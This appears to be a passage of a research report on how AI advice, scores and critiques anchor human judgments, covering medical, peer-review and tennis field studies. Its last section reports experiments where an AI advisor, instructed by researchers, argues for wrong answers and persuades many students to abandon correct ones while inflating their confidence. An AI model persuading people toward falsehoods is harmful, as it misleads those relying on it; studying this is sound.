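Tversky and Kahneman explained anchoring as insufficient adjustment. They proposed that people start at the anchor, move away until they reach a value that seems plausible, and stop there. Someone who considers anything between 25% and 45% plausible would stop at 45% when coming down from 65%, and at 25% when coming up from 10%. Englich points out that this explanation works less well when the anchor is already plausible, because people then have no reason to adjust. In the shoplifter case, both anchors, three months and nine months, were realistic sentences.

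The main rival explanation is selective accessibility. To decide whether nine months is too much, a judge looks for reasons nine months might be right and remembers that this was the woman's twelfth theft. A judge who considers three months is more likely to think about how little harm she did. The facts each judge has in mind then influence the sentence they choose. The last of the four studies in *Playing dice with criminal sentences* found that incriminating arguments came to mind more readily after a high demand than after a low one.

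The two explanations lead to different predictions about whether judging first protects against anchoring. If people adjust from a starting point, someone who already has her own estimate should start from that, and a later AI score should have much less influence. If anchors work by directing attention, a score she sees after finishing can still lead her to search the file again for facts that fit it, and a flag on a specific payslip directs her attention there explicitly.

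Recent tests have not settled whether adjustment or selective accessibility better explains anchoring. *A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators*, a preregistered experiment with 1,968 people, varied many features of the anchor and the task. The results fitted adjustment better than selective accessibility, and also fitted the view that anchors have the most influence when a person's own estimate is noisy. But in *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, Röseler, Incerti and colleagues found no support for a central prediction of the adjustment account, that people with less time should end up closer to the anchor. Their four studies had 898 participants, and the anchoring effect disappeared in the two that used unconventional answer formats.

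### Which anchoring effects hold up

The largest summary is *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis of 2,601 effect sizes. The average effect was 0.825 standard deviations, and it stayed large after corrections for extensive publication bias. If answers follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.825 means that a random person shown the high anchor gives a higher answer than a random person shown the low anchor about 72% of the time, compared with 50% without anchoring. For assessors whose scores have a standard deviation of 7 points, the gap would be almost 6 points, enough to decide many cases near a pass mark.

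The size of the effect varied a lot between studies. It was smaller or absent when the anchor was a random number, when it came from a different dimension (a length before a question about weight, say), or when people just happened to see it, so the wheel and dice experiments are poor guides to its typical size. An AI score is on the same scale as the judgment, and the person has a reason to consider it, so it is the kind of anchor with the strongest evidence behind it. *A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators* likewise found less anchoring when the anchor was less informative about the answer.

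Warning people about anchoring may not help much. In three replications with 657 people, Röseler (2024) found that anchoring was robust and that telling people about it in advance did not reduce it. The metastudy found that debiasing instructions did reduce the effect, so the evidence is mixed. Still, there is some reason to doubt that the AI Act's requirement for awareness of over-reliance, which does not apply to exempt systems, would have much effect by itself.

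### AI scores and labels as anchors

When an AI system is often right, it is sensible for people to move their judgments somewhat toward its answer. Researchers in this field often call all such movement anchoring, which makes it sound worse than it is. Comparing these judgments with unaided ones shows at least whether people end up more accurate.

Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, made such a comparison with 28 pathology experts, most of whom had more than 15 years' experience. The experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images, then did so again two weeks later with an AI system's estimate on the screen. It was a working system that was highly accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest. With the AI, the experts' average error fell from about 14.4 to 12.0 percentage points.

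In a statistical model of the final estimates, the expert's own earlier figure had a weight of 0.55 and the AI's figure 0.44. The AI's weight was 0.48 under a ten-second countdown and 0.41 without time pressure. These weights probably overstate the AI's influence. Experts who look at an image a second time will sometimes correct an earlier mistake even without AI. The correction brings them closer to the truth, and so closer to any reasonably accurate AI, and the model attributes that change to the AI's influence. A group that repeated the task without AI would have shown how much of the 0.44 was due to the AI.

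The results were less favourable where a threshold mattered. One method of DNA sequencing needs a sample with at least 25% tumour cells. An expert who would have estimated 30%, but moves halfway towards an AI estimate of 18%, ends up at 24%, below the threshold. In 67 of the 560 AI-assisted assessments, an expert crossed the threshold to the AI's side. This corrected a mistake in 29 cases and made a correct answer wrong in 38 (7% of all assessments). So although the AI reduced the average error, the reversals it seemed to cause were harmful slightly more often than helpful. Some experts would have crossed the threshold on a second look anyway, so the 7% is also an uncertain measure of the AI's effect.

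Suggested categories can sway judgments even more than suggested numbers. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review from October 2026, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists used a standard scale to rate how suspicious mammograms looked. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, which the radiologists believed was from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

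| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped here, unlike in the sentencing experiments, but even the most experienced readers got fewer than half of the wrongly labelled mammograms right. The experiment had no readings without a suggestion, so we can't tell how many they would have got right unaided. The test was also harsh, because 12 of the 40 suggestions were wrong, immediately after a start in which all of them were correct. Even so, inexperienced radiologists got only a fifth of the wrongly labelled mammograms right, and it is hard to believe they would normally do that badly.

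### Showing the AI before or after the person's judgment

In the advice experiments of the previous section, people gave their own estimate before seeing the advice, and they still moved an average of 39% toward it. This is evidence against the assumption that people stick to a judgment once they have made it. But those experiments do not show how much further people would have moved if they had seen the advice at the start.

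Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, tested whether judging first protects against anchoring with 19 veterinary radiologists. Each examined 40 X-rays of dogs and decided which of 33 possible findings were present. An AI system gave its confidence in each finding and marked those at 60% or above with a red triangle. Eleven radiologists saw the AI output together with the image. The other eight recorded provisional diagnoses, then saw the output and could revise them.

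| | AI shown with the image | Radiologist judges first |
|---|---|---|
| AI-flagged findings marked as present | 71% | 65% |
| Accuracy, all findings | 91% | 90% |
| Accuracy on clear-cut findings when the AI was right | 96% | 94% |
| Accuracy on clear-cut findings when the AI was wrong | 62% | 66% |

The "clear-cut" findings are those on which the researchers expected radiologists to agree most, so the correct answer is more reliable. Judging first made the radiologists less likely to follow the AI, whether it was right or wrong. This raised their accuracy by 4 points when the AI was wrong and lowered it by 2 when the AI was right, so judging first would improve overall accuracy only if the AI were wrong more than a third of the time, and this AI was wrong 6% of the time. These differences are uncertain because there were so few radiologists, but in general, protection against anchoring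 helps most when the AI's answer is wrong.

The red triangles also allow a cleaner test of anchoring. A finding to which the AI gives 59% confidence hardly differs from one at 61%, but only the second gets a triangle. Radiologists who saw the AI's output from the start marked 20% of the findings just below the threshold as present and 48% of those just above it, a jump of 28 points. Among those who judged first, the shares were 25% and 40%, a jump of 15 points. The triangles can't explain most of this smaller jump, which presumably reflects real differences between the findings, because this group had decided before seeing them and rarely changed anything. The 13-point difference between the two jumps is a fair estimate of the triangles' effect. The effect was concentrated in findings that were not critical for the animal's health, so the radiologists seem to have relied on the triangles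 mainly where less was at stake.

The radiologists who judged first changed only 70 of 10,560 diagnoses after seeing the AI output. Those 70 changes were 5% of the cases in which they had disagreed with the AI.

Physicians who worked with a language model behaved very differently. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) gave 70 American doctors written cases based on real patients. The doctors listed possible diagnoses with evidence for and against each, named a final diagnosis and proposed next steps. One group saw an analysis by a customised GPT-4 before answering. The other answered first, using only conventional resources, then pasted their answers into the system, which gave its own analysis and a critique comparing the two. This second group's initial answers also served as the baseline without AI.

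Doctors scored 75% without AI, 82% with the AI as a second opinion and 85% with the AI first. The overall difference between the two orders was not statistically reliable, but doctors who saw the AI first scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts that would affect a patient. Since the AI scored at least as well as the doctors it assisted, being pulled toward its answers mostly helped them.

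In the group that judged first, the score for diagnosis and next steps changed in more than four cases out of ten, rising in 52 cases and falling in 12 (8%). Fourteen of the 43 doctors in this group never discussed anything with the AI beyond the required steps, but all fourteen still changed their answers after reading its output.

Several differences between the experiments could explain why the doctors changed their answers so much more than the radiologists did. The radiologists answered 33 yes-or-no questions per image and saw a percentage for each, with no argument. The doctors wrote open answers, which are easier to revise partially, and read a reasoned critique of them. They also had to decide explicitly whether to keep or revise each answer. The trial did not vary these features one at a time, so we can't tell which mattered most. But AI that comments on an official's finished assessment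 resembles the doctors' system more than the radiologists'.

### What judging first does and does not do

Reasonable evidence supports the claim that judging first *reduces* anchoring. An AI output that people haven't seen yet cannot influence their initial judgment, and the radiologists' final judgments also stayed further from the AI's when they judged first. Outside medicine, *First Impressions* (2026) found that AI summaries of user reviews influenced people most when they came before the reviews. Summaries that came afterwards often led to no revision at all. *Bias by Necessity* (2026) found that just reading the background information before seeing an anchor weakened the anchor's effect. Its figures need some caution, because it reports an effect size of 0.52 but its own averages imply nearly 0.8.

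Reducing anchoring does not reliably improve accuracy. Fogliato and colleagues summarise three earlier experiments with lay people. Judging first led to slightly better predictions in one, made no detectable difference in another, and reduced reliance on wrong advice in the third. In their own study, radiologists gained nothing overall, and those who judged first did somewhat worse on the decisions that mattered. The best argument for judging first is that people's errors then differ from the AI's, which makes combining the two opinions worthwhile. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), 110 people made a choice, saw AI advice and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 55% to 73%. In most groups the AI alone was right 66% of the time, so people and AI together did better than either alone. They did best when the AI's stated confidence was a good guide to whether it was right.

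Judging first also leaves a record of the initial answer, as long as someone keeps it. Fogliato and colleagues could count revisions only among the radiologists who judged first, because nobody knows what those in the other group would have concluded alone. Everett and colleagues likewise needed the doctors' earlier answers to identify the 12 cases in which their answers got worse. However, the initial answer is independent only if the person hasn't already seen the AI's, and working practices can expose people to the AI's answer first. In German breast screening, radiologists could see the AI's "normal" tag in the list of cases before opening them. According to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, some read all the "normal" cases with the AI software and then switched to other software for the rest. They therefore saw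 the AI's result before making their own judgment, regardless of the order the procedure prescribed.

The exemption rules depend on the stronger claim that a person who has finished judging will mostly keep her conclusion. The data do not support this as a general rule. In *What's the Difference?* (2026), people chose a diagnosis and then heard an AI voice confirm or contradict it. They kept their first choice in 76.5% of all trials, but nearly all the changes followed a contradiction, so people must have switched after contradictions considerably more often than the overall rate of 23.5%. They took an average of 6.0 seconds to decide after a contradiction and 2.7 after a confirmation, which leaves little time to reconsider a diagnosis. Confirmation also raised confidence by about one point on a seven-point scale, relative to contradiction.

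People sometimes keep a judgment they made before seeing a recommendation. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) tested decisions about emergency blood transfusions, with recommendations that appeared only after a delay. When the recommendation was wrong, 29 correct answers given beforehand did not change, and only two answers changed to a wrong one after it appeared. However, participants chose when to answer, and those who answered early were probably the surest. Together with the radiologists' results, these findings show that people can resist a late, unexplained recommendation. The doctors' results show that a late opinion with reasons can change many answers, in their case mostly for the better. A regulator therefore cannot tell from the order of events alone whether a system materially influences decisions.

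Another drawback of putting the person first is that the AI may anchor on her answer, which the rules do not address. Everett and colleagues had instructed their system to analyse each case independently before considering the doctor's answers. They later compared 29 cases from each group. When the system had the doctor's answers, 48% of its supposedly independent lists contained all three of the doctor's diagnoses. When it had not seen any answers, only 3% of its lists contained all three diagnoses that a doctor in the other group had given for the same case. Newer models may be better at following such an instruction. But if a critic reads a conclusion before it checks the evidence, its agreement is weak confirmation, because it may partly be repeating that conclusion. An advisor can avoid this by working from the file alone, but a tool that flags errors in finished work cannot, because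 it has to read the work.

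## AI comments on finished work in clinics and peer review

Most of the systems described so far gave people an answer. Two large field trials, one in Kenyan clinics and the other at a machine learning conference, tested software that reads what a professional has written, points out possible faults, and lets her decide what to do about them. This is closer to what the exemption rules describe. A third study, of tennis umpires, shows how people's judgments change when they know that a machine may correct them.

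### A traffic light for clinicians' notes

Penda Health runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of medical training and a supervised internship and treats everything from colds to high blood pressure. In January 2025 Penda introduced a new version of AI Consult, a tool that checks clinical officers' notes while the patient is still there. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how it works. Each time the clinician completes a field in the electronic record, such as the diagnosis or medication, and moves to another, the software sends the notes so far to GPT-4o, a language model made by OpenAI. The model returns a colour, a reason for it, and an action to consider.

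- Green means no concerns, and the clinician sees a check mark.
- Yellow means a moderate concern. A bell appears, which she can open or ignore.
- Red means a safety-critical problem. A pop-up appears, and she must acknowledge it before she can continue.

A clinician can acknowledge a red alert and change nothing. In one of Penda's examples, a clinician removed an unnecessary antibiotic from a prescription after seeing a red alert about it.

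AI Consult is mostly a critic, but its suggested actions can amount to advice. It also comments during the visit, whereas the European condition concerns completed human activity. Penda first considered running the check only when a patient left the room for the laboratory or the pharmacy. In tests, clinicians had often explained the plan to the patient by then and were uncomfortable taking it back, so Penda moved the check earlier. This is awkward for a rule that favours comments on finished work, because a correct comment may do the least good once the work is finished.

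### Fewer errors in the records

From late January to mid-April 2025, Penda gave AI Consult to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics. The study covered nearly 40,000 visits. For the other half, the software ran silently and logged the colours it would have shown, so Korom and colleagues could see how often visits ended on red when clinicians saw no alerts.

A group of 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, rated a random sample of 5,666 visits for errors, without knowing that the study was about an AI tool. They rated the patient's history, the tests, the diagnosis and the treatment plan on a scale from 1 to 5, where 1 or 2 meant a clinically meaningful error. In the main study period, which began in March, clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than colleagues without it. Combined with the study's figures for how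 many visits it took to avert one error, these relative reductions imply about 29 diagnostic errors per 100 visits instead of about 35, and about 49 treatment errors instead of about 57.

The raters often disagreed about what counted as an error. Agreement between pairs of physicians was 0.23 for diagnosis and 0.22 for treatment, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Such random disagreement makes a real difference between the groups harder to detect but doesn't create a false one.

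A more serious problem is that the raters saw only the record. Clinicians with AI Consult wrote longer notes, about 600 characters compared with 490 by the end of the study. If a clinician listens to a child's chest and forgets to write it down, a rater may conclude that she never did it. A prompt to complete the notes then removes an "error" without changing the child's care. This probably explains part of the 32% drop in history-taking errors, the largest reduction. It explains less of the drop in wrong prescriptions. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis, which is another reason to give weight to the later trial by a mostly different team.

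### How often clinicians acted on the alerts

At first, the alerts mostly didn't change what clinicians did. In the early weeks, 35–40% of visits in the AI group ended with a red alert unresolved, about the same share as among clinicians who saw no alerts. Treatment errors were only 4% lower in the AI group that first month, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Penda then made the software faster and more reliable, coached clinicians individually, and told each clinician how their share of unresolved red alerts compared with their colleagues'. The share of visits that ended with an unresolved red alert fell to 20% in the AI group and stayed at 40% in the other group. So once clinicians reliably saw the alerts and had reasons to act on them, the alerts roughly halved the share of visits that ended with a serious warning from the software.

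The reductions of 16% and 13% are therefore the effect of a critic combined with a campaign to make people listen to it. The clinicians formally kept full control, but someone whose employer ranks her on unresolved alerts has a reason to clear them whether or not she agrees. That is good for patients only if the alerts are usually right. The colours were informative, as the physicians found meaningful errors in 46% of diagnoses that ended on red, 35% of those on yellow and 21% of those on green. Still, they saw no meaningful error in more than half of the red diagnoses, and in some of these the clinician was presumably right to overrule the software. In the green diagnoses where they did find an error, the check mark may have reassured the clinician when she should have looked again.

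*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial from later in 2025 that counted clinicians' responses to individual alerts. A panel of six Kenyan family physicians reviewed 1,000 red alerts and what clinicians did about them.

| Response to the red alert | Share of alerts |
|---|---|
| Followed fully | 19.5% |
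| Followed partly | 57.3% |
| Not followed | 23.2% |

About three-quarters of the alerts thus led to notes or plans that at least partly matched the advice. The panel considered 92% of the advice mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 4% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Yet it found the clinician's response justified in only 28% of cases. Since nearly all the advice was sound but clinicians fully followed only a fifth of it, most of the unjustified responses presumably relied on it too little.

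Clinicians who follow an alert haven't necessarily changed their minds because of it. An alert may flag a missing temperature, which the clinician can add without changing her diagnosis, and some clinicians would have taken some of the recommended steps anyway. The comparison with silent alerts in the earlier study is better evidence that AI Consult made a difference, though even there a clinician could sometimes turn a red alert green just by adding a detail.

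NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* describes a four-month-old boy who came to a Penda clinic with a fever and a stuffy nose. The clinical officer, Vyonne Njeri, thought he had a cold. A yellow alert from the AI tool recommended checking his heart because his heart rate was high. She heard a murmur and referred him to a specialist, who confirmed a congenital heart defect. Njeri made the judgment herself, but she said she would have missed the defect without the alert, and that the tool's recommendations help her about half the time.

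### Better plans but no clear difference in recovery

Agweyu and colleagues designed their 2026 trial mainly to test whether patients did better when clinicians used AI Consult. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool and enrolled 9,691 patients. In a sample of 2,000 visits, the records of clinicians with the tool had about 1.7 times the odds of a higher rating for diagnosis, for treatment plan and for completeness.

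The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned emergency or hospital care, and harm such as a missed diagnosis or death. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other group, but after adjustment for the clinic and the clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI. Neither difference was statistically significant. The adjusted estimate is compatible with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more.

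The adjustment reverses the direction of the result, probably because the two groups were spread very unevenly over the clinics. At one clinic, the AI group saw 90 patients and the comparison group 585, while at another the numbers were 1,088 and 401. If the AI group saw more of its patients at clinics where treatment fails more often, the raw rates make the tool look worse than it is. The adjusted figure is the better estimate, and in 14 of the 16 clinics the estimate favoured AI. Still, NPR reported a 23% decrease in treatment failures without mentioning that the AI group had slightly more of them before adjustment, which makes an uncertain result look too favourable.

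Clinicians can make better decisions without noticeably changing such an outcome, because most people who visit a primary care clinic have infections that clear up whatever the clinician does. If AI Consult prevents 7 treatment errors per 100 visits, as the first study suggests, and one in 50 of those errors would have led to a treatment failure within two weeks, failures would fall from 20 to 18.6 per 1,000 patients. Agweyu and colleagues had planned their trial to detect a fall from 20 to 10. One of them, Bilal Mateen, told NPR that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people.

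Two weeks is also too short to show some of the benefits. The boy with the heart defect might have seemed fine for the whole period if Njeri had sent him home. Treating high blood pressure prevents strokes years later, and not prescribing an antibiotic partly benefits other people, by slowing the spread of resistant bacteria.

Patients may even be less satisfied with a better decision. In the first study, 7.9% of patients who got an inappropriate medicine later sought care elsewhere, compared with 12.3% of those who got only appropriate ones. Korom and colleagues suggest that patients go elsewhere when they don't get the medicine they feel they need. A clinician who follows an alert and withholds an antibiotic may therefore lose the patient to a nearby pharmacy.

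Another possible explanation is that the records improved more than the care, and the trial partly supports this. When Agweyu and colleagues looked at specific actions instead of overall ratings, they found no reliable difference in correct antibiotic use for fever, treatment of high blood pressure, or diagnosis of malnutrition in children. Some of these groups were small, with only 315 feverish patients in the antibiotic comparison, so the trial could have missed a moderate improvement. Spending on antibiotics did fall by about 15 US cents per patient, more than the 4 cents the model cost to run. AI Consult probably improved some decisions, but likely by less than the ratings of the notes suggest.

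### Comments on peer reviews

The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) is one of the largest machine learning conferences. Researchers submitted more than 11,000 papers for its 2025 meeting, and each paper went to about four reviewers. Each reviewer lists the paper's strengths and weaknesses, asks questions, and gives scores, including an overall rating from 1 to 10. The organisers decide which papers to accept partly based on these reviews.

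Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?*, built a system that commented on reviews about an hour after a reviewer had submitted them. It looked for three faults:

1. **Vague criticism.** If a reviewer wrote only that a paper lacked novelty, the system asked her to explain why and name similar work.
2. **Misunderstandings.** If the paper already answered a reviewer's question, the system pointed her to the passage.
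3. **Unprofessional remarks.** If a reviewer attacked the authors personally, the system suggested that she rephrase.

Nearly all the comments were about vagueness, because the system was allowed to point out a misunderstanding only when it could quote the paper as proof. The designers did not give it the reviewer's scores and instructed it not to comment on remarks about ratings. It was also not supposed to suggest new criticisms. Only the reviewer and the conference's programme chairs could see the comments, and the reviewer was free to ignore them.

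The researchers randomly selected 22,467 of 44,831 reviews for feedback. The system posted comments on 18,946 of these and found nothing to criticise in most of the others. Of the reviewers who got comments, 26.6% revised their text, compared with 9.4% in the control group, so the comments led roughly one reviewer in six to make a revision they would not otherwise have made. Those who revised after getting comments added 80 words on average. A language model, which the researchers had checked against their own labels, counted 12,222 adopted suggestions, fewer than one in five of the nearly 70,000 the system made.

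The revised reviews seem to have been better. Two AI researchers compared 100 pairs of original and revised reviews without knowing which was which, and preferred the revised one 89% of the time. In these pairs, the reviewers had adopted most of the suggestions they received, so the figure doesn't describe the average revision.

In one example, a reviewer asked how the method performed on Llama, a family of language models. The system replied that one of the paper's tables appeared to contain those results, so the reviewer replaced her question with a harder one about Llama 3 on a particular dataset. Another reviewer complained that the paper considered too few tasks. The system offered two sample questions to make the complaint more useful to the authors, and she copied both into her review word for word.

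### Whether the scores moved

The feedback had little effect on reviewers' scores, which matter much more to authors than the length of a review because they can lead to rejection. During the review period, 8.1% of reviewers in the feedback group changed at least one score, compared with 7.5% in the control group. The difference is statistically significant but amounts to only about one extra reviewer in 170. The average change in scores did not differ detectably between the groups. After authors replied to the reviews, more reviewers changed scores in both groups, 31.7% with feedback and 30.6% without, and the average changes again did not differ detectably.

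The conference accepted 32.3% of papers with at least one review in the feedback group and 30.8% of papers with no such review, a difference that was not statistically significant. By a rough calculation from the number of papers, the data are consistent with anything from a fall of 0.3 percentage points to a rise of about 3. The trial therefore rules out a large effect on acceptance, but not an effect of one or two points, which would matter to many authors at a conference of this size.

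Zou and Thakkar write in their summary for the conference, *Leveraging LLM feedback to enhance review quality*, that the lack of a difference is consistent with the system's aim of improving the discussion, not arguing for or against papers. That seems right, but AI that helps write the review itself may have a different effect. Russo, Horta Ribeiro and Davidson (2025) report in *The AI Review Lottery* that AI-assisted reviews raised papers' scores and acceptance rates at the 2024 conference.

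However, among reviewers who got comments, those who revised their text were more likely than the rest to lower their score for the paper's soundness and to raise their stated confidence. The feedback may not have caused this, because reviewers who revise probably differ from those who don't. But spelling out objections in more detail could plausibly make a reviewer believe them more firmly, just as people became more confident when advice agreed with them. A critic that only asks for reasons could therefore make people more confident in a conclusion without changing it.

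### What reviewers said about the comments

Reviewers' own accounts mostly fit the statistics. For *What Happens When Reviewers Receive AI Feedback in Their Reviews?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2026) surveyed 51 reviewers who had received AI comments at the same conference and interviewed nine of them. Those who revised had usually added explanations or examples, clarified their wording, or told the authors more precisely what to do. One described the changes as "Some language changes, but not my decisions".

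Reviewers who did not revise often found the comments generic or redundant, while others objected to the timing. One interviewee disliked the system for acting as a critic after he had completed his draft, and said, "Once I've finished writing, I won't go back and revise again." The exemption rules are based on the assumption that people behave this way, but if the comment was right, ignoring it was under-reliance. More experienced reviewers were less likely to revise, perhaps because they had less to improve or saw less reason to take instruction from a machine.

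On average, the survey respondents did not feel less responsible for their reviews. But people are bad at judging what has influenced them, as the dice experiment with lawyers showed, so the trial's scores are better evidence that reviewers kept their conclusions. The survey sample was also unusually willing to revise. 57% had changed their reviews, about twice the share in the trial, so the survey is more useful for understanding how reviewers responded than for estimating how many did.

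Chen and colleagues suggest that if every reviewer gets the same requests for more detail year after year, the requests may gradually change what the field regards as a good review. A trial that lasts for one conference cannot detect this, because both groups share the same norms.

### Umpires who know that a camera may overrule them

A critic can also change a judgment before commenting on it. In 2006, professional tennis began letting players challenge line calls. After a challenge, the Hawk-Eye system reconstructs the ball's path from several cameras, and a stadium screen shows where the ball landed. If the umpires were wrong, Hawk-Eye's result replaces their call. The umpires make their first call without seeing that result, but they know that a player may challenge the call.

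Almog, Gauriot and colleagues (2024), in *Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction*, compared first calls in 109 matches before players could challenge and 589 matches afterwards. Hawk-Eye had recorded the ball in both periods, so they knew which calls were wrong even when nobody had challenged them. In a version of the paper from November 2026, they report that the umpires became more inclined to call close balls "in":

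- When the ball landed up to 20 mm outside the line, wrong "in" calls rose by 8.6 percentage points, from a base of about 25%.
- When it landed up to 20 mm inside the line, wrong "out" calls fell by 4.1 points.

Umpires seem to have shifted toward wrongly calling balls "in" because that mistake was less embarrassing to correct. Under the rules of tennis, correcting a wrong "in" call during a rally decides the point. A wrong "out" call stops play, so the chair umpire has to judge whether the player could have returned the ball, and either award the point or have it replayed. Players can dispute that decision in front of the whole stadium.

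Changes within matches support the same conclusion. After Hawk-Eye publicly corrected an umpire, the umpire's next close calls shifted away from the type of mistake just corrected, and the shift was larger after a wrong "out" than after a wrong "in". Almog and colleagues also cite two studies that found similar shifts in umpires' decisions under the challenge system Major League Baseball introduced in 2026.

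The tennis data show no overall sign that people become careless when a machine will catch their mistakes. Among balls landing within 100 mm of the line, the share of wrong first calls was 1.1 percentage points lower with review, a difference that could be due to chance. On the closest serves, however, the share of wrong first calls was 7.3 points higher with review.

The study was not randomised, and tournaments with and without review differed in other ways. When Almog and colleagues compared only tournaments they had observed both with and without review, the shift was about 30% smaller and no longer statistically reliable. The change in umpires' calls is therefore likely but not certain. Hawk-Eye also overrules people in public, whereas AI Consult and the ICLR system only prompt them to reconsider.

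Even so, something similar may have happened in the clinics. In the AI group, the share of visits in which the first alert was red fell from 45% to 35% over the study, while it stayed between 45% and 50% among clinicians who saw no alerts. Korom and colleagues take this as a sign that clinicians learned to avoid common mistakes. The clinicians may also have learned to write records in a way that avoids red alerts. In either case, the critic had changed their initial judgments. The shift leaves out this influence, which only a comparison with people who never see the critic can reveal.

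The direction of such a change depends on what the critic looks for and which corrections are unpleasant. If a benefits office's software flags doubtful refusals, and each flag leads to an awkward talk with a supervisor, officials may start to grant more borderline claims. The office would then see few flags and few reversals, and might wrongly conclude that the software had little influence.

### Narrow tasks and large effects

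The two AI trials seem to support the idea that a critic with a narrow task will have a small effect on people's conclusions. The ICLR system commented on how reviewers expressed and justified their criticisms, and average scores did not detectably change. AI Consult commented on the whole visit, including the diagnosis and the treatment. Raters who judged the visits from records found about 6 fewer diagnostic errors and 7 fewer treatment errors per 100 visits among clinicians who used it.

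Hawk-Eye does not fit the pattern. It has the narrowest task of the three, a single ruling on a single ball, but that is the same ruling the umpire makes, and umpires changed their calls just because Hawk-Eye might check them. A critic's influence seems to depend more on how close its comments come to the grounds for the decision than on how many things it may comment on. The designers at ICLR kept their system away from those grounds by withholding the scores and ruling out comments on them. Penda could not have done the same, because a tool that is not allowed to question a diagnosis or a prescription would be of little use as a safety net.

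Other differences could also explain the results. AI Consult interrupted clinicians with pop-ups, and their employer coached them to use it, whereas ICLR reviewers were free to ignore the AI's comments. Clinical officers with many patients and no specialist at hand may also have had more to learn from a language model than published researchers did. There are still too few field studies to tell how much of the contrast comes from the critic's task.

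The comparison is not reassuring about the benefits office software. Checking one income figure against the payslips is a very narrow task, but when the household's income is close to the limit, the outcome of the claim depends on that figure.

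## AI that argues with people or agrees with them

The benefits software only shows the official a flag. A chatbot could also give reasons and answer her objections. For example, if she objected that the payslips leave out the claimant's overtime, the chatbot could reply that the employment contract rules out paid overtime. Its tone could also vary, so that the same advice came with more confidence than it deserves, or with praise for how carefully she has handled the file.

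It is hard to know in advance whether discussing a question with an AI helps people judge it. People might detect a wrong recommendation more easily in a conversation than in a one-line hint, because their questions can expose a bad argument. But a fluent system can also produce a plausible reason for a wrong answer, and another when the person doubts the first.

### Talking people out of correct answers

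*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which participants answered 30 two-option questions, mostly about physics and probability, and rated their confidence. One question was whether a billiard ball is smoother than the Earth would be if shrunk to the same size. Participants then discussed five of the questions with an advisor, for up to five minutes each, and answered those again. The researchers had told the advisor which answer to argue for.

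Over the first four conversations, the advisor built a track record as either reliable, always arguing for the correct answer, or unreliable, always arguing for the wrong one. Some participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, while others got no feedback. The main results come from the fifth conversation, in which the advisor always disagreed with the participant.

In the third experiment, with 420 students, the fifth question was the one each student had answered correctly with the most confidence, 95% on average. The AI, GPT-4.5, now argued for the wrong answer regardless of its record. About half of the students talked with it, and the rest saw only a static one-line hint that named the wrong answer as correct. The table gives the share of students who switched to the wrong answer.

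| | AI right four times before | AI wrong four times before |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation, with feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Conversation, no feedback | 38% | 48% |
| Static hint, with feedback | 25% | 6% |
| Static hint, no feedback | 19% | 16% |

With feedback, students followed the reliable AI far more often than the unreliable one. That was sensible in general, but the 67% who followed it here had learned that the AI was reliable, so they gave up a correct answer they had been almost certain of. Feedback on past answers protects people from an advisor that is usually wrong, but it can make a good advisor's rare mistakes more persuasive.

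Without feedback, students did not become detectably more sceptical of the AI after it gave four wrong answers in a row. The experiment shows that they either did not notice the errors or did not act on what they noticed. It does not show that people prefer an AI that is always wrong, because the difference between 48% and 38% could easily be due to chance. In the earlier conversations without feedback, when the AI disagreed with a student, it persuaded her 81% of the time if its answer was true and 48% of the time if it was false. Students therefore resisted about half of the false claims. Jones and colleagues suggest that they were sure enough to keep their own answers, but not to conclude that the advisor was unreliable. Officials are often in the same position, because nobody tells them which of their closed cases they got right.

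Across all groups, 42% of students gave up their correct answer after a conversation with the AI, compared with 17% after a hint. The AI's track record mattered for hints as well, so people may treat it mainly as a sign of whether the next answer is right, whether or not they have built rapport with the advisor.

The first two experiments ended with a question the student was unsure about. With feedback, students agreed with the reliable AI 95% of the time and with the unreliable one 61% of the time. Without feedback, the figures were 90% and 89%. In the experiment with feedback, students' accuracy on this question was 51% before the conversation and 47% after it, while their average confidence rose from 21% to 76%. Accuracy could hardly have risen, because the AI argued for the wrong answer about half the time, but nothing in the conversations justified such a large increase in confidence.

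### Human advisors and the advantage of being right

The fourth experiment compared GPT-5 with other participants as advisors. Each advisor had to argue for an assigned answer, and everyone they advised got feedback. People ended up agreeing with the AI in 83% of all conversations and with the human advisors in 65%, including conversations in which both sides agreed from the start. In first conversations that began with a disagreement, the AI persuaded people 83% of the time and the human advisors 50%.

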